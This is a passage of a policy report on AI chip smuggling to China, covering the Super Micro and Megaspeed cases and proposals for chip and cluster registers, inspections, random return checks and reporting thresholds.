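Smugglers can also divert a server before it reaches its intended data centre. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Days later the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). A missing server is also easy to explain for a while, because it could still be in its box. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that data centres often keep new machines boxed for weeks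 or months, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

An owner could instead let inspectors count the servers and then ship them out, because an inspection only shows what was there that day. Taking working machines out of their racks is more trouble than diverting sealed boxes, and the Hsu case did not involve it. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* relays a report that five people involved in smuggling claimed to have got past recent inspections by Super Micro. They might have moved the servers afterwards or shown the inspectors something else.

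Remote access involves no shipment. The table shows which checks could detect each route. A network check here means timing a chip's replies to a trusted server.

| Route | Paper record | Register | Inspection | Network check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale through a shell company | Sometimes, if the buyer's finances look wrong for the order | Only if someone verifies the declared owner and site | Yes, if the servers have left the declared site | Only if the chip also moves |
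| Relabelling and re-export | Rarely, because the papers are false | Only if an official looks up the serial number | Yes, if customs opens the box | Yes, once the chip is online or overdue |
| Diversion in transit | Yes, if officials compare records from both ends | Yes, if the owner must prove arrival | Yes, unless decoys fool the inspector | Not until the chip is online or overdue |
| Removal after inspection | Rarely | No, unless the owner reports the move | Only at the next visit | Yes, fairly quickly |
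| Remote access | Only in the cloud provider's customer records | No, if it lists only owners and sites | No, if it covers only the hardware | No |

A network check can flag a boxed chip only once the chip's first report is overdue, so the rules would have to set a deadline for that report. If a buyer can say for six months that the servers are still waiting to be installed, smugglers have six months before anyone investigates.

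### The Super Micro case

The largest American prosecution concerns servers built by Super Micro, a California company. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, unsealed in March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

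According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Meanwhile, the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents to persuade Super Micro's own compliance staff that Company-1 was the end user.

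Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The shipments were hurried because the United States was due to start requiring licences for chip shipments to Southeast Asia in mid-May, under a framework that the Trump administration then scrapped. Business Standard reports that Liaw allegedly wrote in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A chip register with an announced start date could cause a similar rush, especially if it did not cover chips sold earlier.

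To fool inspectors, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummy servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors came in August 2025, and the Commerce Department planned its own check for December. Before that check, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, put them on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed during the inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

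Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. It also reports that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which denies receiving them. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives March 2027 as the new date for Liaw's trial.

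If the allegations are true, a register alone would have made the deception more convincing. It would have shown Company-1 as the owner and the warehouse as the location, and an inspector would have found the right serial numbers there. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the dummies. A network check would have been a stronger test because it doesn't rely on labels. The dummies could not have responded to it, and the real chips could only have responded from China or failed to respond.

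### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is much less settled. The company denies wrongdoing, and US authorities have not announced charges against it. According to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, making it the largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

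Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarised the early allegation that Megaspeed either let Chinese companies use its chips or re-exported them to China. Unlicensed re-export to China would break American rules, but renting out chips in Malaysia was generally legal until the rules changed in November 2026.

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) is the most careful public account of the servers' movements. Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations. Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere other than the companies had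 declared.

To answer this, the police needed records from the countries where the servers had started out and ended up, as well as Singapore's own, so they asked the United States and others for help. The ministry says Super Micro, which it describes as a supplier relevant to the investigation, gave limited cooperation. Super Micro replied that it had responded to all of Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed had never been its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*.

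In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations, but they warned her for providing information she knew to be inaccurate. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open in November 2026, 21 months after it began. With a register that several governments could search, the police could have looked up each server's declared owner and site immediately, though they would still have needed to check whether the servers were there.

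The American inquiry began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June American agents and Singaporean police carried out a check at the company, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that same month.

Huang explained this decision when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Megaspeed, the customer, had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments. Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", Huang said, and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, then stopped the sales. A customer might refuse an inspection for other reasons, such as its own clients' confidentiality, so the refusal doesn't prove that any boxes were empty or missing. But it gave Nvidia good reason to stop selling,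 which was probably the strongest measure the company could take by itself.

Even that may not have worked. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. He also asked whether Nvidia's list had covered two of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. If it did not, a refusal to deal with Megaspeed would have left those subsidiaries free to order.

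BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Exports to companies on this list need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not say that any diversion took place.

At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, after saying in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. He said the problem lay "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", and insisted that Nvidia had complied with export rules and had not knowingly diverted anything. In Megaspeed's case, Nvidia had earlier said that an internal inquiry found no evidence of diversion, according to AllMind AI. Huang testified that the company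 still had no proof but was investigating. His acknowledgment that smuggling had occurred therefore isn't evidence against Megaspeed in particular.

### How many chips?

Participants in the policy debate cite an estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The estimate is rough because nobody counts smuggled chips, and the true number could be far higher or lower. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* cites experts who put the total at "perhaps hundreds of thousands", without tying it to a single year.

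The dollar amounts in court cases allow a rough check on the scale. At the price mentioned earlier, about $300,000 for a server with eight chips, the $510 million in servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 would have held about 13,600 chips. All of Company-1's purchases would come to about 67,000 chips, and the $160 million in Hsu's case to about 4,300. Newer servers cost more, so the real numbers may be lower. One alleged scheme involving tens of thousands of chips makes a national total of 140,000 a year believable, but doesn't confirm it.

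Estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China from 2023 to 2025 depend heavily on whether Megaspeed's chips are assumed to have all reached China or to be in Malaysian data centres. Its $4.6 billion in imports would buy roughly 120,000 chips at the same price. This uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether smuggling has grown since 2024. The American government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, but prosecutions may have increased because more investigators are working on these cases.

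### When the chip never moves

None of these totals should include remote access. An engineer in Shanghai can send a program and data to a data centre in Johor, train a model on the chips there, and download the result. The chips don't move or change owner, so even a perfect location check would correctly show that they are all in Malaysia.

The cluster in Jakarta described earlier worked this way, and larger Chinese companies have apparently done the same. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a report that a data centre due to open in Malaysia in 2027, with hundreds of millions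 of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, is expected to serve a Chinese technology company.

Detecting remote access requires examining the cloud provider's contracts, bills and usage records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power providers supply to each customer, and rate this as moderately effective. A Chinese company could still rent through a subsidiary or shell company in another country, and the auditor, like the seller of a server, would then have to find out who is really behind the customer. Location checks could make renting more popular, because they would make smuggling riskier without affecting remote customers.

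## Could a government keep and check a register of AI chips?

The United States could probably start a register of new AI chips fairly quickly, because it would need help from only two or three companies. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed the idea before the 2024 election, put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD above 95 percent. It would be much harder to keep the register accurate after chips are resold, for example by a reseller in Malaysia to a firm in Thailand. But officials might need to check only a random sample of a few hundred chips a year to learn that thousands had gone missing.

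### Who would keep the register

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for governments to check how companies train large AI models. Inspectors would examine records stored on a random sample of chips, so they would need a directory of who owns each chip. A group of governments would track each batch from the factory, and whoever last held a batch would be responsible for any chips that disappeared.

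Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a stricter version. Governments would declare the identifiers and locations of their chips to an international organisation. Owners could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, warehouses and chip-destruction facilities, except for a limited time in transit. Baker offers this as evidence that such a system could work but does not recommend it.

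Other proposals start with American export controls. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a pilot in which BIS would issue export licences almost automatically, provided the exporter reported where the chips went. BIS already requires similar reports for certain high-performance computers. Convergence Analysis expects that manufacturers would list new chips in a register and owners would then report each transfer.

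Another proposal would have an international non-profit record who rents chips from cloud companies as well as who owns them. This would cover remote access, which a list of owners and sites misses. But a non-profit could not make Nvidia or a cloud company report anything unless governments gave it that power. BIS is the obvious keeper of a register for export controls, since it already receives the licence applications and shipping filings.

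### What an entry would contain

A workable entry could be short.

| Field | Content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number, linked to the chip's cryptographic key | Manufacturer |
| Model | For example, Nvidia H200 | Manufacturer |
| Owner | Legal name, company number and the people in control | Buyer, with the seller's confirmation |
| Site | Address of the data centre or warehouse | Owner |
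| Status | In storage, in transit, in use, under repair, lost or destroyed | Owner |

Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells a server with eight chips to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur. The manufacturer has already entered the chips' identifiers and model in the register. The distributor reports the sale, and the cloud company confirms it within a week and adds the address of its data centre. Both reports are needed because a distributor who could update the register alone could name a buyer that knows nothing about the sale.

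A year later one chip fails. The cloud company reports the identifiers of the old chip and its replacement, so that an inspector doesn't mistake the repair for a theft. When it moves the server to Johor, it reports the new address and an expected arrival date. Eventually it scraps the server. Scrapping is the easiest event to fake because a destroyed chip leaves little to inspect. Baker suggests that inspectors could watch the destruction, or that owners could keep old chips in storage until they are obsolete. Either way, the entry should stay on the register, marked as destroyed.

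The owner field needs the most checking before a sale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters mostly collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add parent companies, major shareholders and the people who ultimately own the business. Software would compare these names with American restricted-party lists. They rate this check as moderately effective, because it depends on the software's data and a careful smuggler can hide behind several layers of companies.

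CNAS would exempt buyers with eight chips or fewer from inspections as long as such buyers remain a small part of the market. But eight chips fill one high-end server, and a smuggler could buy one server through each of 50 shell companies. It would be safer to register small purchases too, and to look for buyers that share an address or a director.

### What a false report would cost

ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* would make sellers responsible for telling BIS about second-hand sales and lost or destroyed chips. This should work well for the first sale, because Nvidia and the big server builders have a lot to lose. But in later sales, the seller may be a small reseller in a country where BIS has few staff.

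American law gives the government some power over that reseller. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment by the Justice Department and then extradition. BIS would probably need the local government's help to read the reseller's records. Existing law also deals mainly with illegal resales, while a register needs reports of legal ones too.

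Convergence Analysis thinks making two foreign companies report a sale between them would require a drastic expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused would lose access to American supplies, including future AI chips. Allied governments would probably object to so much American surveillance of their companies. A gentler method, which CNAS suggests for large exports, is a contract that requires the buyer to get the appropriate BIS licence before reselling.

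The loss of future supplies would worry a cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but would hardly worry a shell company that exists for a single deal. Fear of punishment has not been a strong deterrent either. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) points out that the smuggling of American technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. However, prosecutors have since brought several chip cases.

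The plan for a non-profit register includes a deposit of perhaps 5 percent of a chip's price, which the manufacturer would pay and the registered owner would get back in five yearly instalments. On a $40,000 chip that is $2,000, or $400 a year. A smuggler who sold an eight-chip server in China for $300,000 would forfeit at most $16,000, a loss the smuggler could absorb. The deposit would do more to encourage honest owners to keep their records up to date, and officials could ask about chips whose instalments went unclaimed.

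### Papers, visits and cameras

Avellar and Grunewald rate five ways of checking a chip's location without timing signals by how hard they are to evade. "High" means that a check is hard to evade even for a well-funded buyer with state backing, "medium" means that a sophisticated buyer could evade it, and "low" means that a moderately well-funded buyer could. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, and nobody has tested the checks against real smugglers.

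| Check | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Smugglers can forge papers and hide who owns a company |
| Site visit | High | The inspector can handle the machines and switch them on |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | The owner could substitute a synthetic video feed |
| Guided video walkthrough | Medium | The owner's staff hold the camera, though they can't predict the instructions |
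| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | The owner has to produce the chip itself at short notice |

An auditor checks documents by picking some chips at random and tracing each one through the licence and the shipping records described earlier. This suits direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. Further down the chain, the auditor needs records from foreign resellers, which BIS already has trouble getting.

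Before a site visit, the owner would send the inspector a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff attending. The inspector would then find a random sample of the listed machines. After the Super Micro case, which involved dummy servers, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that equipment works, examine labels for tampering and check the credentials of whoever shows them round. The best test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with its cryptographic key. Because visits are expensive, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where another check has found a problem.

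Fixed cameras cost less once the owner has installed them. Each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate so the auditor knows which device the pictures come from. A second camera would keep it in view and record any tampering. With laser scanners around the racks as well, a cheat would have to fool two systems at once. Suitable equipment may be hard to find. The cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not commercially available, and Avellar and Grunewald found one ordinary model that seemed suitable but could not confirm that it records its location or the time.

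In a guided walkthrough, the auditor directs an employee with a camera over a live video link, and might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Such requests make it hard to fake the video in advance, though software that alters video as it streams is a growing threat. The video also shows mostly the outside of a server, so a dummy with the right label might pass unless the auditor asks to see the server running.

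### Asking for the chip back

A return request avoids most of these problems because BIS can examine the chip. In CNAS's version, BIS would draw identifiers from the register every two weeks and write to the owners. Owners would then have to meet Avellar and Grunewald's deadline of 24 to 48 hours and use an established courier. Staff at the embassy, consulate or trade office would scan the chip's identifier, look for tampering and check where the parcel came from. CNAS expects them to return the chip within a day or two, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

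The "high" rating may be a little generous, and Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS proposal. A courier could fly from Shenzhen to Singapore with one chip in hand luggage well within 48 hours and then post it from a local address, although CNAS assumes that nobody could get a chip out of China in time without attracting attention. A smuggler with thousands of chips in China would have to repeat this every time BIS drew one of them, and a single failure would lead to an investigation. The check would still make large-scale smuggling riskier, and a 24-hour deadline would be better than a 48-hour one.

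A returned chip also proves less about where it was kept than a visit does. The chip was probably in the country, but it could have come from any warehouse there.

Data centres already remove and replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about nine in every 2,000 a year. CNAS had expected about 100 in every 2,000, based largely on older hardware and manufacturers' specifications. Under its scheme, data centres would have to remove only one chip in 2,000 each year, so the extra work would be small even at the lower replacement rate.

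The 0.45 percent figure is based on only about five replacements a year at one site, and a busy commercial cluster may wear out its chips faster. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied an earlier stage of the same system and found that its A100s were in use about half the time and its H100s, which were still new there, about a fifth of the time. Each H100 at the site is also joined to an ordinary processor in a "superchip", so the owner would have to send more than the GPU.

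### How many chips to check

Suppose a company has registered 2,000 chips and secretly sold 200 of them. An inspector who picks one identifier at random has a 90 percent chance of picking a chip that is still there. The chance that two picks both turn out fine is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and it keeps falling with every further pick. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one missing chip is:

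1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10 percent of the chips are missing, 29 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same chance. The formula allows for picking the same chip twice, so it slightly overstates the number of checks needed.

Suppose the company has replaced every missing chip with a substitute, and inspectors recognise only half of the substitutes. The share they can detect falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, so they need 59 checks instead of 29. If inspectors can't recognise the substitutes at all, no number of checks will help, so better tests are worth paying for as well as more inspections.

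The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share missing, whatever the size of the stock. CNAS estimated in 2023 that a million export-controlled chips were already abroad, and it wanted to detect the loss of 10,000, about enough for a large training cluster. It calculated that 229 checks would detect such a loss with 90 percent confidence, so catching one within any six months would take about 460 checks a year. If the stock grows to ten million, 10,000 chips are only 0.1 percent of it, and about 5,000 checks a year are needed. Small-scale smuggling would usually go undetected. If 500 chips were missing from a million, 460 checks would have only about a 21 percent chance of detecting any of them.

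Shavit's plan needs far more checks because it is meant to detect a single forbidden training run, which might occupy only about 1,300 of the world's chips for a month. With ten million chips in the world, Shavit estimates about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors.

This arithmetic assumes that the inspector chooses the chips, since an owner who could choose would offer the ones that are still there. The inspector also has to sample individual chips from the whole register, because a check of 299 chips in one building applies only to that building. Baker adds a minimum holding period for warehouses and data centres, because otherwise an owner could always claim to have just shipped the chip that the inspector asked for.

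The calculation also assumes that the list is complete, since an unregistered chip can't be selected. To find unregistered chips, Baker would have inspectors count the machines in server rooms, check rooms that supposedly hold none, and watch the exits in case staff try to remove hidden chips.

Honest mistakes would also cause checks to fail. If half a percent of entries were out of date because of unreported repairs and moves, 299 checks would have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, even if nobody had smuggled anything. A failed check should therefore lead to questions and perhaps a visit before anyone accuses the owner.

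### Money and inspectors

BIS is a small agency for this work. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that it has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to oversee all American exports of dual-use goods. CNAS reports that BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, on goods of every kind. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap.

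CNAS estimates that a full programme of random checks would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000, which is less than 3 percent of the requested budget. Most of the cost is salaries for three people at headquarters and one in each of 30 offices abroad, so extra checks add little to it. A pilot could cost under $1 million.

These estimates date from 2023 and may be low. CNAS allows less than ten minutes of an inspector's time per chip. Avellar and Grunewald expect embassies to need secure storage, set procedures and staff who can spot a replica or a swapped serial number. They suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

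They propose that BIS accredit private auditors to carry out visits and video inspections. BIS would set the standards and receive the reports, and the auditors would do most of the travelling. No such system exists yet. It could grow faster than a government agency, but an auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to exporters, choosing which serial numbers to check and repeating some inspections with its own staff. It would need enough inspectors to do those repeat inspections, so private auditors can't fully replace a bigger budget.

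### Secrecy, old chips and foreign chips

Companies may not want rivals to know how many chips they own or where they keep them. The plan for a non-profit register would make this information public by default, which would help researchers and journalists but also give thieves and spies a list of addresses. The American government keeps export filings confidential for commercial and security reasons, and BIS could do the same with the register. It could still answer another government's question about a particular chip, as states must do for aircraft under the Chicago Convention.

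Another worry is that inspectors visiting a data centre might see or copy something valuable. Shavit proposes removing any storage that holds data and then taking the chips to a neutral site. A return request does much the same, which is one of its main advantages over a visit.

Chips sold before the register began are a more serious problem. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands, and that governments might be unable to find many of them. BIS could enter every identifier from the manufacturers' sales records, along with the last known buyer, and ask those buyers where the chips are now. Buyers who want more chips would have a reason to answer, and investigators could start with the identifiers that nobody claimed. The gap should matter less over time, because the computing power that a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years. In the meantime,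 smugglers would have an incentive to trade in unregistered chips.

An American register would not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make for themselves. This is only a small weakness for enforcing American export controls, since the register's purpose is to find American chips that have been diverted. It would matter much more under an agreement that limited how much computing power each country could use, because China could follow every rule about Nvidia chips and still expand with its own. China would then also have to keep a register and let others check it. Shavit and Baker propose that inspectors monitor production at the chip factories. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make sufficiently advanced chips.

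## Could large computing clusters be registered?

A government could register the largest AI clusters on its territory more easily than it could register individual chips. When BIS proposed reporting rules for large clusters and AI models in 2024, it expected them to cover 15 companies at most. The United States abandoned the plan a few months later. A register would work less well if an owner split a cluster into small sites, and worse still if a government wanted to hide a cluster.

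A large cluster fills a building or a campus, so it is harder to hide than a single chip, which a smuggler can carry in hand luggage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 6 megawatts (MW), similar to around 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 120 MW. The owner has to get planning permission, a grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, so the local council, the power company and several suppliers know about the site. At $40,000 each, the 100,000 chips alone would cost $4 billion, which few companies could afford.

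One register entry can cover a cluster of 100,000 chips, but it gives only their combined computing power and doesn't identify each chip. If the owner secretly sold 2,000 of them, the site would still have 98 percent of its declared capacity, and an inspector might not notice. A cluster register therefore can't replace a chip register for catching smugglers. It is better suited to showing a government who can train the most powerful models, and where.

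### The American reporting duty

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order provisionally defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and capable in theory of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023).

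BIS began in January 2024 with a compulsory survey of companies it believed were developing powerful models. That September, it proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register (2024). A company would email BIS each quarter if it had acquired a cluster above the threshold or planned to acquire one within six months. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS would therefore often learn of a cluster before it began operating.

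The order called for each cluster's location and capacity, but the topics BIS listed for its questions in the proposal were mostly about AI models, and none mentioned location. BIS could have added a question about it, since the list was only a minimum. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), failing to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for the owner of a $4 billion cluster, but the prison term would be a stronger deterrent for an executive.

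President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rules. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says the order showed that such reporting is administratively workable. That claim seems too strong, because the quarterly system never started. Ansari also objects that American, European and British rules rely on companies' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical way to check them.

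### How many chips make a large cluster

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20. But a chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, an H100 is about twice as fast, so about 50,000 are enough. Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified a format, so an owner with 70,000 H100s could have argued that the duty didn't apply.

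BIS did specify that owners would count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and would ignore "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and can double a chip's advertised speed. The table follows both conventions, using Nvidia's published speeds for the H100 and the newer B200.

| Chip | Number format | Operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
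|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | About 1 × 10^15 | About 100,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | About 2 × 10^15 | About 50,000 |
| B200 | 16-bit | About 2.25 × 10^15 | About 44,000 |
| B200 | 8-bit | About 4.5 × 10^15 | About 22,000 |
| B200 | 4-bit | About 9 × 10^15 | About 11,000 |

The last row is the most doubtful, because the order counted operations "for training AI" and developers use 4-bit numbers mostly to run finished models.

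Export rules avoid most of this problem with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000 TPP with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because it processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

A threshold also goes out of date. As chips get faster, more sites reach 10^20, which is a reason to raise it. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this efficiency triples every year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. This is a reason to lower the threshold if the register is meant to cover everyone who can build a dangerous model. The order required the Commerce Department to update the numbers regularly, but didn't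 specify how to weigh these two considerations.

### Splitting a cluster

Suppose a company splits 120,000 H100s equally between two data centres. Under the order's provisional definition, it would not have had to report them, because neither site reaches 10^20 operations per second when measured with 16-bit numbers. The 2024 proposal dropped the single-site condition, so the two halves would have counted as one cluster if a network faster than 300 gigabits per second joined them. The company could still have avoided reporting by using a slower link.

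A slow link used to be a serious handicap for training, but it is becoming less of one. According to Scher and Thiergart, Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers have found ways to train with much less communication between sites. A rule based on whether machines work on the same task would be harder to avoid than one based on cable speed, but also harder to check from outside.

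Splitting the ownership causes a different problem. If two companies each own 60,000 chips in the same building, it is unclear from the proposal whether either possesses a reportable cluster. The simplest remedy would be to require the network's operator to report everything connected to it.

BIS tried to deal with splitting in an export rule that took effect in November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. It adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

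The Jakarta cluster described earlier shows how far apart the two thresholds are. Its 2,300 chips reach only about a twentieth of 10^20 operations per second, so a register based on the 2023 order would have left it out. If a Chinese company rented all of them, it would have roughly seven times the new limit. A high threshold and a short list are enough for a government that wants to know who can train the largest models, but finding Chinese companies that rent chips abroad requires looking at far smaller sites.

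### Data centres that BIS approved in advance

The Data Center Validated End User scheme, which BIS created in October 2024, was closer to a working cluster register. Operators had a reason to provide information, because once BIS had approved a data centre, suppliers could ship chips to it without a separate licence each time. The scheme covered countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under an American arms embargo.

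According to the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to describe its network, its security and any ties to companies on American restricted lists, and normally had to name its current and potential customers. The End-User Review Committee, made up of several government agencies, would also consider whether the host country's government had given assurances about safe use. Approved operators had to let American officials inspect the site, and could transfer chips within the country only to their own other approved locations.

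The operator had to send BIS a report every January and July covering, as appropriate, its current stock of chips, when the chips had arrived and who had received them, how it was using the computing power, and who its customers were. The customer list mattered most, because it would have shown remote access. But the scheme was voluntary, so an operator that disliked inspections could use ordinary licences instead, and BIS expected only about ten applications.

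The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS published in January 2025, built on this scheme. It required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most favoured. It also split approved operators into "universal" and "national" groups. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that universal operators, which had to come from the United States or certain allied countries, could build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation, while national operators could build only in specified locations.

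The framework capped how many chips national operators in each country could receive and limited where universal operators could put their computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. To apply the caps, BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country. It never had to do this, because shortly before companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, it announced that it would not enforce the framework.

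BIS formally rescinded the framework and removed the Data Center Validated End User scheme in the same November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Two months earlier, Avellar and Grunewald had suggested that BIS could require other data centres to keep inventory logs like the scheme's.

The new rule has a narrower reporting duty. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS will therefore get regular reports from American companies but will rely on licence applications and conditions for most others.

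### Registers for energy and security

The European Union already collects information about data centres for a different purpose. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their electricity use, water use and other figures to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024. On Scher and Thiergart's power estimate, 500 kilowatts could power about 400 H100s, so the American threshold was around 240 times higher than the European one.

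The database doesn't record which chips a data centre contains, and the directive exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection. Still, it gives European governments a list of sites to start from, and adding a few questions about AI chips would make that list much more useful for registering large computing clusters.

Britain designated data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would impose security and incident-reporting duties on data centres with a capacity of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if they serve only their owner. A regulator enforcing these duties would know who operates the large sites, but not necessarily how many AI chips they hold.

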